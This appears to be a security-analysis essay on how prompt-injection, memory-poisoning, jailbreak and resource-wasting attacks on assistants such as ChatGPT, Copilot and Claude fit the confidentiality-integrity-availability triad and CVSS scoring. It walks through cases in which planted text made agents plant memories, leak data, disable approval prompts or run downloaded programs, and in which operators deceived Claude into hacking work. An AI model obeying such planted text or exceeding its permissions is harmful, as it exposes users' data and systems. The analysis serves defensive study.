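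The ratios understate the waste for the programming agents. The figures in the table come from decoys in skill files, reusable instructions a programmer gives an agent. The agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzle, so Claude Code's visible output also grew, from 2,495 tokens to 10,545. Every program still passed its tests, so a programmer who checked only the result would not have noticed anything wrong.

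Kumar and colleagues price GPT-5's output, which includes its reasoning, at $10 per million tokens. The extra cost of one attacked answer about a web article is therefore:

(3,610 − 560) × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0305

If 100,000 questions led GPT-5 to the planted text, the extra cost would be $3,050, or about $15,000 with the optimised decoy. The total bill would rise less than the sixfold increase in reasoning, because each question also comes with about 7,500 tokens of input, which the attack hardly changes. The vendor, or a company that had built its own product on the vendor's API, would pay the extra cost, and subscribers would pay nothing more.

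These results are given in tokens, but longer reasoning also takes more time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, GPT-5's 3,050 extra tokens would delay the answer by about half a minute. That is a slight loss of availability, since the American definition requires "timely" access. If the user doesn't notice the delay, the harm is mainly financial. The 2026 survey still calls this a loss of availability, which is a loose use of the term. Availability is more clearly lost when the extra reasoning uses up a token limit, because the user may then pay for an incomplete or empty answer.

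In the programming tests, the researchers ran the real Codex and Claude Code on files they had prepared, so these tests count as exploits of live products. In the question-answering tests, they gave prepared documents directly to commercial models. Those tests measure how much extra computation a decoy causes once a model has read it, but do not show that ChatGPT or Gemini would find one on the web.

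Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts missed the decoys, which contain nothing that looks like an attack. Having another model remove irrelevant text worked against decoys fitted to the document, but it roughly halved the accuracy of the answers because the model also removed necessary information. Kumar and colleagues also propose basing the amount of reasoning on the user's question alone. This seems more promising because, like ChatGPT's limit of ten calls, it doesn't require recognising the attack.

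### ChatGPT's crawler

In January 2025 the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported a flaw that could be used to flood other people's websites with requests from OpenAI's servers. Part of ChatGPT's API accepted a list of web addresses, and OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches web pages, requested every address on it. According to Flesch's advisory, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025), OpenAI neither limited the length of the list nor checked whether the addresses all led to the same site. A single request to OpenAI could therefore make the crawler send thousands of requests to a victim's site.

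Flesch rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality or integrity. The rating includes a "changed scope", which means the harm falls on something other than the flawed system. ChatGPT itself kept working, its conversations stayed private and its answers were unaffected, so the attack broke none of the three properties if they apply only to the vendor's own product.

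It makes more sense to count the victim's website too, as CVSS does. Otherwise the classification would leave out a serious defect in OpenAI's software that only OpenAI could repair. This case differs from a criminal asking a chatbot for help with a break-in, because the missing limit was a fault in the product. But the label "availability" then doesn't show whose service is at risk, and a security team that checks only whether ChatGPT is running would miss the problem.

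Flesch's demonstration sent 50 requests, too few to disrupt most websites. It showed that OpenAI's servers would multiply requests on a stranger's behalf, but it did not demonstrate the resulting outage, which is a reasonable inference. OpenAI later disabled that part of the API, according to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*. Flesch says OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns the servers, ignored or dismissed the reports until journalists took an interest.

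### Agents that stop work

An agent that notices a planted instruction can protect its user by abandoning the task, but then the user's work doesn't get done. An attacker who only wanted to stop the work could plant an obvious injection so that the agent would notice it and abandon the task.

Common measures of agent security can leave out whether an agent under attack still finishes the user's job. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal. They gave agents 1,998 tasks in which an outsider had planted instructions and 2,806 ordinary tasks with no attack. They scored the attacked tasks on whether the attacker's goal succeeded, and only the ordinary tasks on whether the agent finished the user's job.

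The planted attacks succeeded against Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, 25.2% of the time, and the agent completed 80.8% of the ordinary tasks. Neither figure measures whether the agent still completed the user's task in the 74.8% of cases where the attack failed. An agent that quit whenever it saw an injection would get a perfect security score without lowering its completion rate on ordinary tasks.

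An agent can also have a low rate of successful attacks because it completes few tasks of any kind. In OpenAI's agent framework, 28.5% of the planted attacks succeeded against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 46.7% against GPT-5.2. But GPT-OSS-120B completed only 36.2% of its ordinary tasks, and Chen and colleagues found that it often tried to follow the attacker's instructions and failed.

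Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks also often refused only after carrying out the harmful action. The researchers suggest this may be because the frameworks send several tool calls at once. A user could then lose both the data and the finished work. In financial settings, agents often ignored obvious injections in their tool descriptions, which is the best response if the agent then finishes the job.

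If an agent does drop the task, the attack's classification depends on whether it is sorted by the attacker's aim or by the final harm. Sorted by aim, it would count as no loss, because the attacker wanted the user's data and didn't get it. Sorted by harm, it would count as a loss of availability, caused directly by the defence. Most users would rather lose an hour's work than have their email stolen, but the lost work is still a harm triggered by the planted text.

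| Case | What the user or victim loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic flood, November 2023 | Access to ChatGPT and the API, on and off for about a day | Real attack on the live service, according to OpenAI's traffic analysis and US prosecutors |
| Planted memory | Every answer, for one user | Proof of concept on live ChatGPT |
| Refused email | One summary, for one reader | Proof of concept on live Copilot |
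| Tool loop | Little, since ChatGPT stopped after about ten calls | Test on live ChatGPT |
| Decoy problems, programming | Time and money | Real Codex and Claude Code, on prepared files |
| Decoy problems, questions | Time and money | Commercial models, given prepared documents |
| Crawler flaw | Possibly a third party's website | 50 requests from OpenAI's live servers |
| Abandoned task | The work the user asked for | Possible in principle; the simulated tests did not score it |

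### Why there are so few reports

Rehberger's catalogue has three availability scenarios and eight confidentiality scenarios. A shortage of attackers does not explain the difference well, since Anonymous Sudan alone allegedly launched tens of thousands of floods, and disruption was the most common purpose of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Collections like Rehberger's rarely include floods because floods need no particular flaw in the product, so they are recorded in status pages and court documents instead. Attacks that disrupt one person's assistant may really be rare, though, because attackers can make money from a stolen inbox but usually not from a refused summary.

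Effective limits partly explain why there are so few reports of tool loops, which OpenAI had anticipated. Rehberger recommends similar limits on the length and running time of each request. But the only evidence for such limits on the four vendors' products is one short experiment on ChatGPT, and a decoy problem can still waste thousands of tokens without exceeding them. Limits also cannot explain why induced refusals are so rarely reported, because refusals use hardly any computing power.

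Researchers have good reason not to demonstrate the largest attacks in full, since taking down ChatGPT would cut off other customers, whatever a vendor's bounty rules allow. By contrast, they can demonstrate data theft on a test account without hurting anyone. Kumar and colleagues used no more than 200 examples from each dataset, partly to avoid adding load to already strained services. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's usage policy forbids getting around its safeguards without the company's support, and that security experts worry about the effect on outside research. Such restrictions matter less for a refused email or a planted memory, which Rehberger tested with a few willing friends or a single account.

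Lack of interest is the most convincing explanation for why so few of these smaller attacks are documented. OpenAI did not consider planted memories a security issue, Microsoft did not consider the conditional email urgent, and Flesch struggled to get an answer from anyone about the crawler. Three responses do not establish a policy, but they give researchers little reason to look for more cases. Victims are also unlikely to report them, because assistants often refuse or fail for reasons unrelated to an attack, and a person whose assistant declines to summarise an email will probably just open it.

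## Attacks that break more than one property

Rehberger lists the false maintenance notice, the planted memory that stopped ChatGPT from answering one user, under availability. It could as easily go under integrity, because a stranger had added a false entry to the user's stored memories before any answer was lost. Whether such an attack counts against the claim that no attack fits more than one property depends on how the analyst picks the label. There are three ways to do it:

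- First property broken: the label is whichever property the attack violates earliest.
- Final harm: the label is the property whose loss the victim ends up suffering.
- Every property broken: the attack gets a label for each property it violates.

Classifying attacks by the first property they break or by the final harm gives each attack only one label, however much damage it does, so neither rule can test whether an attack broke more than one property. To find out, an analyst has to check each attack for breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

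The answer also depends on how integrity is defined. Under the broadest definition, every injection that steals data is a counterexample, and a defender of the claim could fairly object to counting them all. The strongest counterexamples are therefore attacks that steal data and also alter something stored, such as a memory or a permission, because these break integrity even in Saltzer and Schroeder's narrow sense.

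### SpAIware

*Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that breaks both integrity and confidentiality. In May 2024 Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration that used a planted memory to steal data.

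The victim only had to open a hostile web page or document with ChatGPT. Text in it made ChatGPT save a memory containing an instruction to add an image, which could be invisible, to its answers and put the user's words in the image's address. ChatGPT reads its memories in every new conversation, so from then on it sent the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied. The planted text stopped working in July, but Rehberger found another version that worked.

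The attack used an older image channel, which still worked because the macOS app lacked OpenAI's check on image addresses. Earlier image attacks ended with the conversation, but the planted memory carried this one into later conversations, so a single visit to a malicious page could expose months of chats. Rehberger later extended the method so that a compromised ChatGPT kept fetching new instructions from a central server, which let an attacker plant the memory first and decide afterwards how to use it.

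SpAIware breaks integrity and confidentiality on any definition of either. An attacker changed stored information and obtained private conversations, both without permission.

OpenAI closed the image channel in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, released in September 2024. But websites and documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory, as Embrace The Red points out, so an attacker could still mislead the user or stop ChatGPT from answering.

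SpAIware can be counted as two attacks, a planted memory that breaks integrity and a leak that breaks confidentiality. OpenAI handled the reports more or less that way. CVE numbers don't settle the count, because they need not match the number of flaws. Some attacks cannot be split like this, and saying that each step of an attack breaks only one property is a much weaker claim than saying so of whole documented exploits.

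### The Chat with Code plugin

In 2023 ChatGPT could use plugins, small programs from other companies that connected it to outside services. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act on their account at another. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that several of those Rehberger sampled would follow instructions on a web page. One was Chat with Code, which worked with the user's repositories (stored projects) on GitHub.

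In the main demonstration, the user used ChatGPT to visit a malicious page, and the plugin made all of the user's private repositories public. A milder version created a new repository and opened an issue (a report of a problem or task) in every private repository.

The attacker changed the repository's stored visibility setting without authority, which broke integrity. The same change exposed the code to everyone, so it broke confidentiality at the same time. Confidentiality was lost even if no stranger had yet opened the repository. Someone could argue otherwise, but they would also have to accept that copying a company's files to a public website is harmless until the first visitor arrives.

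OpenAI removed the plugin, apparently prompted by a Reddit post rather than by the demonstration. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user had posted that ChatGPT unexpectedly created a GitHub issue, apparently by accident. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and within hours OpenAI withdrew the plugin because it did not ask users to confirm its actions. By then, Rehberger had written to OpenAI at least four times over several months, with little response.

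OpenAI's stated reason was about unauthorised actions, which belong under integrity, while Rehberger's paper lists the case under confidentiality. Asking users for confirmation would have helped with both. It would have helped less with plugins that only read data, because users are unlikely to get a warning before a search that looks harmless, and ChatGPT had several ways to send the results to an attacker.

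### Control of a computer

Anthropic released Claude Computer Use as a beta feature in October 2024. It lets Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots and running commands, as Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* explains. Within days, Rehberger had set up a server of the kind criminals use to control hijacked computers, and a web page that asked the reader to download and run a program. Claude opened the page and downloaded the program. The file was not yet marked as executable, so Claude changed the setting itself, as Willison (2024) noted in *ZombAIs*, and ran it. The computer then connected to Rehberger's server to receive commands.

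Anthropic had advised users to "isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions", according to TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable*. Rehberger's paper classifies the hijack under confidentiality alone, although an attacker who controls a computer can read, alter or delete its files, or switch it off. The attacker may well steal data next, but the demonstration had already broken integrity by running an unauthorised program. The abstract of Rehberger's later talk, published in December 2025 by the CCC, a German hackers' association, lists both confidentiality and "system integrity" among the things that such exploits affect.

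GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, had a flaw in 2025 numbered CVE-2025-53773. Copilot can edit a project's files, which may include the settings of the editor it runs in. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how planted text made Copilot change those settings to turn on "YOLO mode", in which it stops asking the programmer for approval. Copilot could then run the attacker's commands on the programmer's computer.

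This attack first broke integrity, because Copilot altered a stored file that served as a safeguard. Microsoft called the flaw "Remote Code Execution" and rated its effect on all three properties as high, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), a copy of the advisory. The final harm is hard to predict because an attacker can use code execution against any of the three. Michael Stepankin, a GitHub researcher, made a similar point about Copilot's chat function, where The Stack reports that outside text could lead to stolen information or code execution.

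The final-harm rule does not settle how to classify a researcher's demonstration, which stops when the researcher has seen enough. An analyst must choose between the harm already done and the harm that a real attacker would probably have gone on to do.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot. The first involved links that open Copilot with a question already written. The user would normally have to send the question, but Varonis found a way to make Copilot run the text as soon as the page loaded, with the victim logged in.

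The researchers learned from Copilot how to make a link run a prompt automatically. They asked it why a link could not do this and followed each refusal with another question. Copilot eventually named an undocumented setting and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it, but the setting still worked.

The second flaw exposed data from any Gmail, Google Drive or calendar account the user had connected to Copilot. The attacker's text could make Copilot search these accounts, add the results to a web address and fetch that address, just as it would fetch a page to summarise. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

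The third flaw did not need the special link. If the user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, hidden text on the page could add an entry to Copilot's permanent memory while Copilot still returned a normal-looking summary. The entry remained after the user changed their password. In one example, the attacker's entry made Copilot tell the user that a known security flaw posed no risk.

In SpAIware, the attacker planted a memory in order to steal data. In CoSnitch, the attacker could steal an email and plant a false reassurance independently, so the attack has two final harms. Classifying it under one property would mean deciding whether a stolen password matters more than an ignored security warning. The link itself doesn't belong to any one property, because it lets the attacker write as the user, and the harm depends on what the attacker writes.

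Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fixes on August 18, 2026. Neither company knew of any real attacks that used the flaws. Microsoft assigned them a single identifier, CVE-2026-24301.

### How the totals move

The table classifies these five cases and EchoLeak, the theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email. For the two computer takeovers, "final harm" means the harm already demonstrated, and "every property broken" also includes the properties an attacker could break by controlling the machine.

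| Attack | First property broken | Final harm | Every property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | Integrity (a planted memory) | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Chat with Code | Integrity (a changed permission), though confidentiality broke at the same moment | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Claude Computer Use hijack | Integrity (an unauthorised program) | Integrity | All three |
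| GitHub Copilot code execution | Integrity (a changed settings file) | Integrity | All three |
| CoSnitch | Integrity (the attacker's text run as the user's) | Confidentiality, if the theft counts as the main harm | Confidentiality, integrity |
| EchoLeak | Integrity (an answer and a search that the attacker directed) | Confidentiality | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Total | 6 integrity | 4 confidentiality, 2 integrity | 6 confidentiality, 6 integrity, 2 availability |

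All six attacks are integrity attacks when classified by the first property they broke, but four are confidentiality attacks when classified by their final harm. Labeling each attack with every property it broke produces fourteen labels, or ten if attacks that gained control of a computer are labeled only for what the researcher did with that control.

Sorting by the first break would have a larger effect on Rehberger's whole catalogue. Fifteen of its sixteen scenarios involve an assistant obeying planted text, which immediately fails the counterfactual test, so all fifteen would move to integrity. Only the leaked system prompt would stay under confidentiality, and availability would have no entries.

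EchoLeak altered no stored information, so it breaks two properties only if integrity also covers answers and actions. SpAIware and Chat with Code break two even under the 1975 definition, so not every attack fits a single property. Many attacks fit one, such as eavesdropping on encrypted traffic or flooding a service with requests, but most of these don't involve prompt injection.

### How CVSS avoids a single label

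CVSS asks for three ratings. Under version 3.1, a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability counts as 0.56 if it is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The formula combines them into one impact term:

Impact term = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Each bracket is the share of a property that survives the attack. Because the shares are multiplied, a second loss adds less than it would alone, and the result cannot exceed 1. Three high ratings give 0.915.

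Microsoft published its ratings for EchoLeak, and the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces them. Confidentiality is high, integrity is low and availability is none:

1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.657

Further steps turn this into the familiar score out of ten. Microsoft also rated EchoLeak as having a changed scope, meaning that the harm reaches beyond the flawed component. For such flaws the formula rescales the impact term, which here becomes 4.717. It then adds a figure for how easy the attack is, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place. EchoLeak came in over the network, was not complicated, and needed neither an account nor any action from the victim, which gives 3.887, the highest value possible:

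(4.717 + 3.887) × 1.08 = 9.29, rounded up to 9.3

If Microsoft had rated confidentiality alone, the impact term would have been 0.56 and the rescaled impact 3.993:

(3.993 + 3.887) × 1.08 = 8.51, rounded up to 8.6

The low rating for integrity therefore added 0.7 points. It also moved EchoLeak from "high" severity to "critical", which starts at 9.0.

NIST's analysts, who rate flaws independently for the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), disagreed and scored the flaw 7.5 instead of 9.3. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) gives their reason for rating integrity as none: "No integrity impacts identified". That change lowers the score to 8.6. They also rejected the changed scope because they could not identify a security boundary that the attack had crossed, which lowers the score to 7.5.

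An analyst who knows that a stranger's email determined what Copilot searched for and what it left out of its answer would easily find a loss of integrity. The public summary is one sentence about disclosing information, so an analyst who has only that might well find none. "Low" seems about right to me, but a severity score doesn't include the reason for the rating.

Microsoft and NIST often rate the same flaw differently. NVD's comparison covers 40 Microsoft flaws with eight ratings each, and the two organisations agreed on 267 of the 320 ratings. They differed on integrity for eight flaws and on confidentiality for ten.

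Microsoft's own ratings of Copilot flaws are hard to reconcile with one another:

| Flaw | Microsoft's title | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Information disclosure | High | Low | None | 9.3 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Information disclosure | High | None | None | 5.3 |
| CoSnitch | Information disclosure | High | High | High | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-54130 | Information disclosure | High | High | High | 9.8 |
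| GitHub Copilot code execution | Remote code execution | High | High | High | 7.8 |

The Copilot exploits that Rehberger presented in 2026 are tracked as CVE-2026-24299. According to Embrace The Red, they included a version of SpAIware that planted a memory and stole data. Yet the ratings in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) show no loss of integrity, while Microsoft rated the integrity loss as high for CoSnitch, which also planted memories.

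Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also rates the availability impact as high. That rating is even odder, because nothing in Varonis's account kept anyone from using Copilot. The advisory credits two finders besides Varonis's researcher, so Microsoft may have known of effects that Varonis did not describe. By the same formula, CoSnitch would score 8.1 without the availability rating and 6.5 with only the confidentiality rating.

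STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) summarizes the highest-scoring flaw. Copilot failed to check who was using a critical function, which let an attacker disclose information. The flaw might have received high ratings for all three properties because the function could also change or delete data, but the summary mentions only disclosure.

CVSS thus lets an analyst record several losses, but two analysts may record different ones. The final score also doesn't show which properties were lost, since the formula weights all three equally. A flaw rated high for confidentiality and low for integrity gets the same score as one with those ratings swapped.

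### Whether the scores tell attacks apart

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether these scoring systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They chose 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven groups, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and model extraction. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity rated every attack under CVSS and three other scoring systems. The researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them by hand.

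The ratings varied little from one attack to another. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the questions in these schemes are poorly suited to attacks on language models, especially questions with a short fixed list of answers, as in CVSS. They recommend new and more flexible measures.

The method may have produced some of that sameness, because averaging three opinions and rounding the result removes differences. To check their AI raters, the researchers had them score nine older software flaws that people had already scored, and the CVSS ratings matched completely for seven. But those scores had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training, and the check covered only conventional software flaws.

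Microsoft's real CVSS scores for Copilot flaws do vary, from 5.3 to 9.8, but they vary between attacks that look alike. SSVC, another scheme in the study, fits the researchers' conclusion better. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses it to decide which flaws need attention first. CISA rated the technical impact of both EchoLeak and the GitHub Copilot flaw as "total", according to records from GCVE and the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025). In SSVC, "total" can mean either complete disclosure of a system's information or complete control of its behaviour.

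### The case for one label

Giving each attack a single label still has practical advantages. An advisory needs a title, and a customer reading it mainly wants to know what they could have lost. Counting is also easier, because the shares add up to 100% and a category cannot grow just because analysts start assigning more labels per attack. A company that files an attack under two headings may also give it to two teams, each of which assumes the other is dealing with it.

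Microsoft's CoSnitch advisory keeps the detail while giving the attack a single impact label, "Information Disclosure", by rating confidentiality, integrity and availability separately below it. Analysts counting attacks can report how many broke each property and how many broke more than one. The totals for the three properties will add up to more than the number of attacks, because an attack that broke two properties is counted under both.

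Responsibility is the best of the three reasons, but SpAIware shows its risk. OpenAI treated the leak as a security flaw but did not treat the planted memory as one, and strangers could still plant memories after the leak was closed. One person should probably be in charge of each attack, but that person needs to know every property it broke.

If an attack can have only one label, it is better to classify it by the final harm than by the first property it breaks. Nearly every prompt injection breaks integrity first, so a label based on the first break would rarely distinguish one prompt injection from another.

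### Sorting by stage or by construction

Some classifications sort attacks by stage instead of by harm. Reddy and Gujral, for example, matched each step of EchoLeak to a different weakness, and Damianakis and Psounis list a "promptware kill chain" with seven stages. Sorting by stage suits defenders because an attack that needs several steps fails if any one of them fails. For SpAIware, a list of stages would have shown the memory and the image channel as two places to intervene. This approach works less well for Chat with Code, where so much happened in a single step.

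Damianakis and Psounis prefer to sort by construction, meaning how the attacker builds the text that misleads the model. Their classification, PIAtlas, assumes that the attacker has already decided what to ask for and considers which other parts of the text could be changed to get the model to comply. They find six:

- the instruction itself, for example a command to ignore earlier ones
- the apparent source, such as a fake system message
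- legibility, as when the attacker encodes the text to hide it from filters
- the reason to comply, such as a claim of authority
- the situation, for instance a fictional world with different rules
- the form of the response, such as a ban on refusing

EchoLeak falls into two of these classes. Its email disguised the instruction as routine office work for a human reader and cited compliance as the reason not to mention the email. The GitHub Copilot attack needed only a plain instruction in a source code comment, though one variant also used invisible characters. The Copilot attack, which took over a computer, was thus simpler than EchoLeak, which read email, so the classes are a poor guide to severity.

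PIAtlas is also designed to let one attack have several labels. Its classes are separate, but they apply to pieces of text, and an attack may contain several pieces. Of 4,663 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled from public test collections, only 38.3% belonged to a single class. They compare the classes to elements in the periodic table and attacks to molecules, which can combine several elements. Confidentiality, integrity and availability can likewise be distinct properties even though one attack breaks two of them.

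An advantage of classifying attacks by construction is that an analyst can see it in the text, without guessing what the attacker wanted or how far the damage might have spread. A language model did most of the labelling, and on 300 samples its labels closely matched those of the first author, who had not seen them (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Microsoft and NIST agree much less closely on integrity, although two organisations judging a flaw's effects have a harder task than one researcher checking labels against written rules.

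But PIAtlas labels, by design, don't depend on what the attacker asked for. An email that steals the office worker's inbox and one that falsifies a supplier's bank details would get the same label if their wording were otherwise the same. The labels also don't show how the text arrived or how the data left. Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen publicly disclosed attacks and acknowledge that in many of them the decisive trick was in the delivery, such as a hidden comment or an image address. A vendor could use PIAtlas to improve its training against fake system messages and claims of authority, but not to discover that its macOS app was still loading strangers' images.

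## Attacks that fit none of the three properties

SpAIware and the Chat with Code exploit each fit more than one property, but they are consistent with the claim that every attack fits at least one. Training a rival model on answers that a customer honestly paid for may be an exception, though many people would not call that an attack.

Jailbreaks are a better test because vendors plainly regard them as attacks. A user who persuades a model to do something its vendor trained it to refuse gets the requested answer on time, and nobody else sees it. This appears to violate none of the three properties. Two cases of misuse by criminals and spies show how far that is true.

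### The deception of Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. These figures come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders cannot check them.

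Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got around the training by posing as employees of real security companies and telling Claude it was helping to test defences. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. The deception worked until the sustained activity led to the group's detection. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them.

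The harm to the targets is easy to classify. In one example, Claude copied account details and hashed passwords from a database and created a new account that the attackers could use to return. The target lost confidentiality and integrity, even by the 1975 definitions.

But the target's database was not Anthropic's product. Anthropic describes no theft of other customers' conversations, no outage and no change to the model. Claude's answers also pass the counterfactual test, which compares an answer with what the user's request would have produced without interference, because the user was the attacker. Some answers were false. For example, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. As far as anyone knows, these were ordinary model errors, and they hindered the attackers.

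The campaign would fit under confidentiality if the targets' losses counted as effects of a flaw in Claude, just as it made sense to count the harm to the victim's website in the case of ChatGPT's crawler. But counting such losses would not bring jailbreaks in general under the three properties. The crawler flaw could do only one kind of harm, so "availability" described the flaw itself. The lie that worked on Claude might also have worked for a task that took nobody's data. The confidentiality label would then no longer apply, although Claude's weakness would be the same.

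### Stolen access to Azure

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service rents OpenAI's models to businesses, which can access them with an API key. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that outsiders were using stolen keys to make prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses four people, apparently living in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, of supplying the software and the access. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 and alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The security news site Hackread calls this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation*.

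Microsoft does not know exactly how the network got all of the customers' keys, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes credentials collected from public sources. Programmers sometimes publish a key by accident in their code. In that case, the key was no longer secret when the attacker found it, so the main wrong was the use of the key rather than the loss of confidentiality.

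That use cost the customers money, because the network spent balances they had paid for. It was also a loss of availability for any customer who could no longer send requests because the network had emptied the account, but not for one who only received a larger bill.

Microsoft lost control over who used its computers and for what. Its filters check both the request and the finished picture, and Microsoft says the network's software helped users find requests that would get past them. The software could also replace the hidden data that identified a picture as AI-generated with its own. This is clearly an attack on integrity because it alters stored information about where the picture came from.

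| Who was affected | What happened | Property lost |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that the spies broke into | Stolen data and, in one example, a new account for the attackers | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Anthropic | Claude did work that Anthropic had trained it to refuse | Disputed |
| Azure customers | Stolen keys and spent balances | Confidentiality; availability if an account ran dry |
| Microsoft | Unauthorised use of its computers, and evaded filters | Disputed |
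| Celebrities | Fake sexual images of them | None |

Storm-2139 as a whole fits the triad because it began with stolen keys, but theft and misuse can each happen without the other. Three of the users in the complaint, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, used stolen access but seem to have made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules. A paying customer could also evade the filters with a legitimate key, without any breach of confidentiality.

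The harm to the celebrities is the clearest counterexample to the claim that confidentiality, integrity and availability cover every attack. The images were invented, so they disclosed no secrets about the celebrities, and nobody altered the celebrities' records or kept them from using a service. They would have been harmed just as much if the user had paid.

### Adding headings

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. The three basic goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity and compromise privacy, which roughly corresponds to confidentiality. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", which covers jailbreaks. Here the attacker tries to get around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on the system's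 use, such as system prompts and safety training.

Deceiving Claude and evading Azure's filters both fit under this heading. Copying a model in breach of contract probably still fits under no heading if the customer deceives no one, because a contract is not a technical restriction.

The fourth heading, misuse, also overlaps with integrity. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. Anthropic never intended Claude to break into networks, so the espionage campaign meets that definition. They add that such attacks exploit the trust users place in these systems, which makes most sense if the user is the victim. Their index lists direct prompt injection under all four goals but indirect prompt injection under only the first three. Misuse therefore seems to cover attacks in which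 the user breaks the owner's rules.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* adds five objectives, three of which matter here. Safety includes preventing harmful instructions and policy bypasses. Accountability means being able to trace what happened and who was responsible. The network undermined this by acting through other people's accounts and offering to replace the data in the pictures. Agency control means a model doesn't exceed the user's intent, its permissions or an organisation's policy.

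The espionage campaign is an awkward fit for agency control. Claude did what its users intended but broke Anthropic's policy, and the definition of agency control includes both user intent and vendor policy without ranking them. The survey marks jailbreaks as threats to integrity and safety and leaves agency control blank for them.

The survey's table also marks each of its eleven attack families under at least one of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the survey challenges the triad less than its list of eight objectives suggests. The additional objectives describe the attacks more fully, but no family is classified by them alone.

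Dissatisfaction with the triad is much older than language models. Parker (1995), in *A New Framework for Information Security to Avoid Information Anarchy*, drew on more than 3,500 cases of computer abuse and proposed three more elements:

- Utility: information remains usable. A company that encrypts its only copy of a file and loses the key still has the file but cannot use it.
- Authenticity: information is genuine. In Parker's example, a distributor prints a complete book under a more famous publisher's name.
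- Possession: the owner keeps control of the information. Thieves who steal an encrypted file and never read it have taken possession without breaking confidentiality.

Two of these fit Storm-2139 well. Swapping the data that identifies a picture's origin is much like swapping the publisher's name. Possession, which for Parker includes control over the use of software, describes what happened to Azure better than any property in the triad. Microsoft's lawyers independently reached a similar idea in one of their seven legal claims, trespass to chattels (interference with someone else's movable property), which refers to a "possessory interest in their computers and software".

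Another old scheme, Howard and Longstaff's *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), lists "increased access" alongside disclosure, corruption and denial of service. That category would cover the three Azure users who gained unauthorized access and did nothing else wrong.

Parker's scheme has more trouble classifying the deception of Claude. Anthropic lost control over how people used its software, which suggests a loss of possession, but Parker's list of threats puts misuse under integrity and authenticity. Parker also claimed that exactly one element covers each of the six example losses, then conceded that a breach of confidentiality always involves a loss of exclusive possession too. Doubling the elements from three to six therefore did not make them mutually exclusive, and Parker allowed that new technology might require more.

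### The argument for integrity

Others would rather stretch an existing heading than add one. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and explicitly rejected NIST's fourth category, because they consider misuse a kind of integrity loss. They acknowledge that a jailbreak may leave the model's file untouched, which counts against them. Their answer is that it breaks the guardrails and makes the model behave differently from how its developers programmed it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

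1. The vendor's rules are part of the system.
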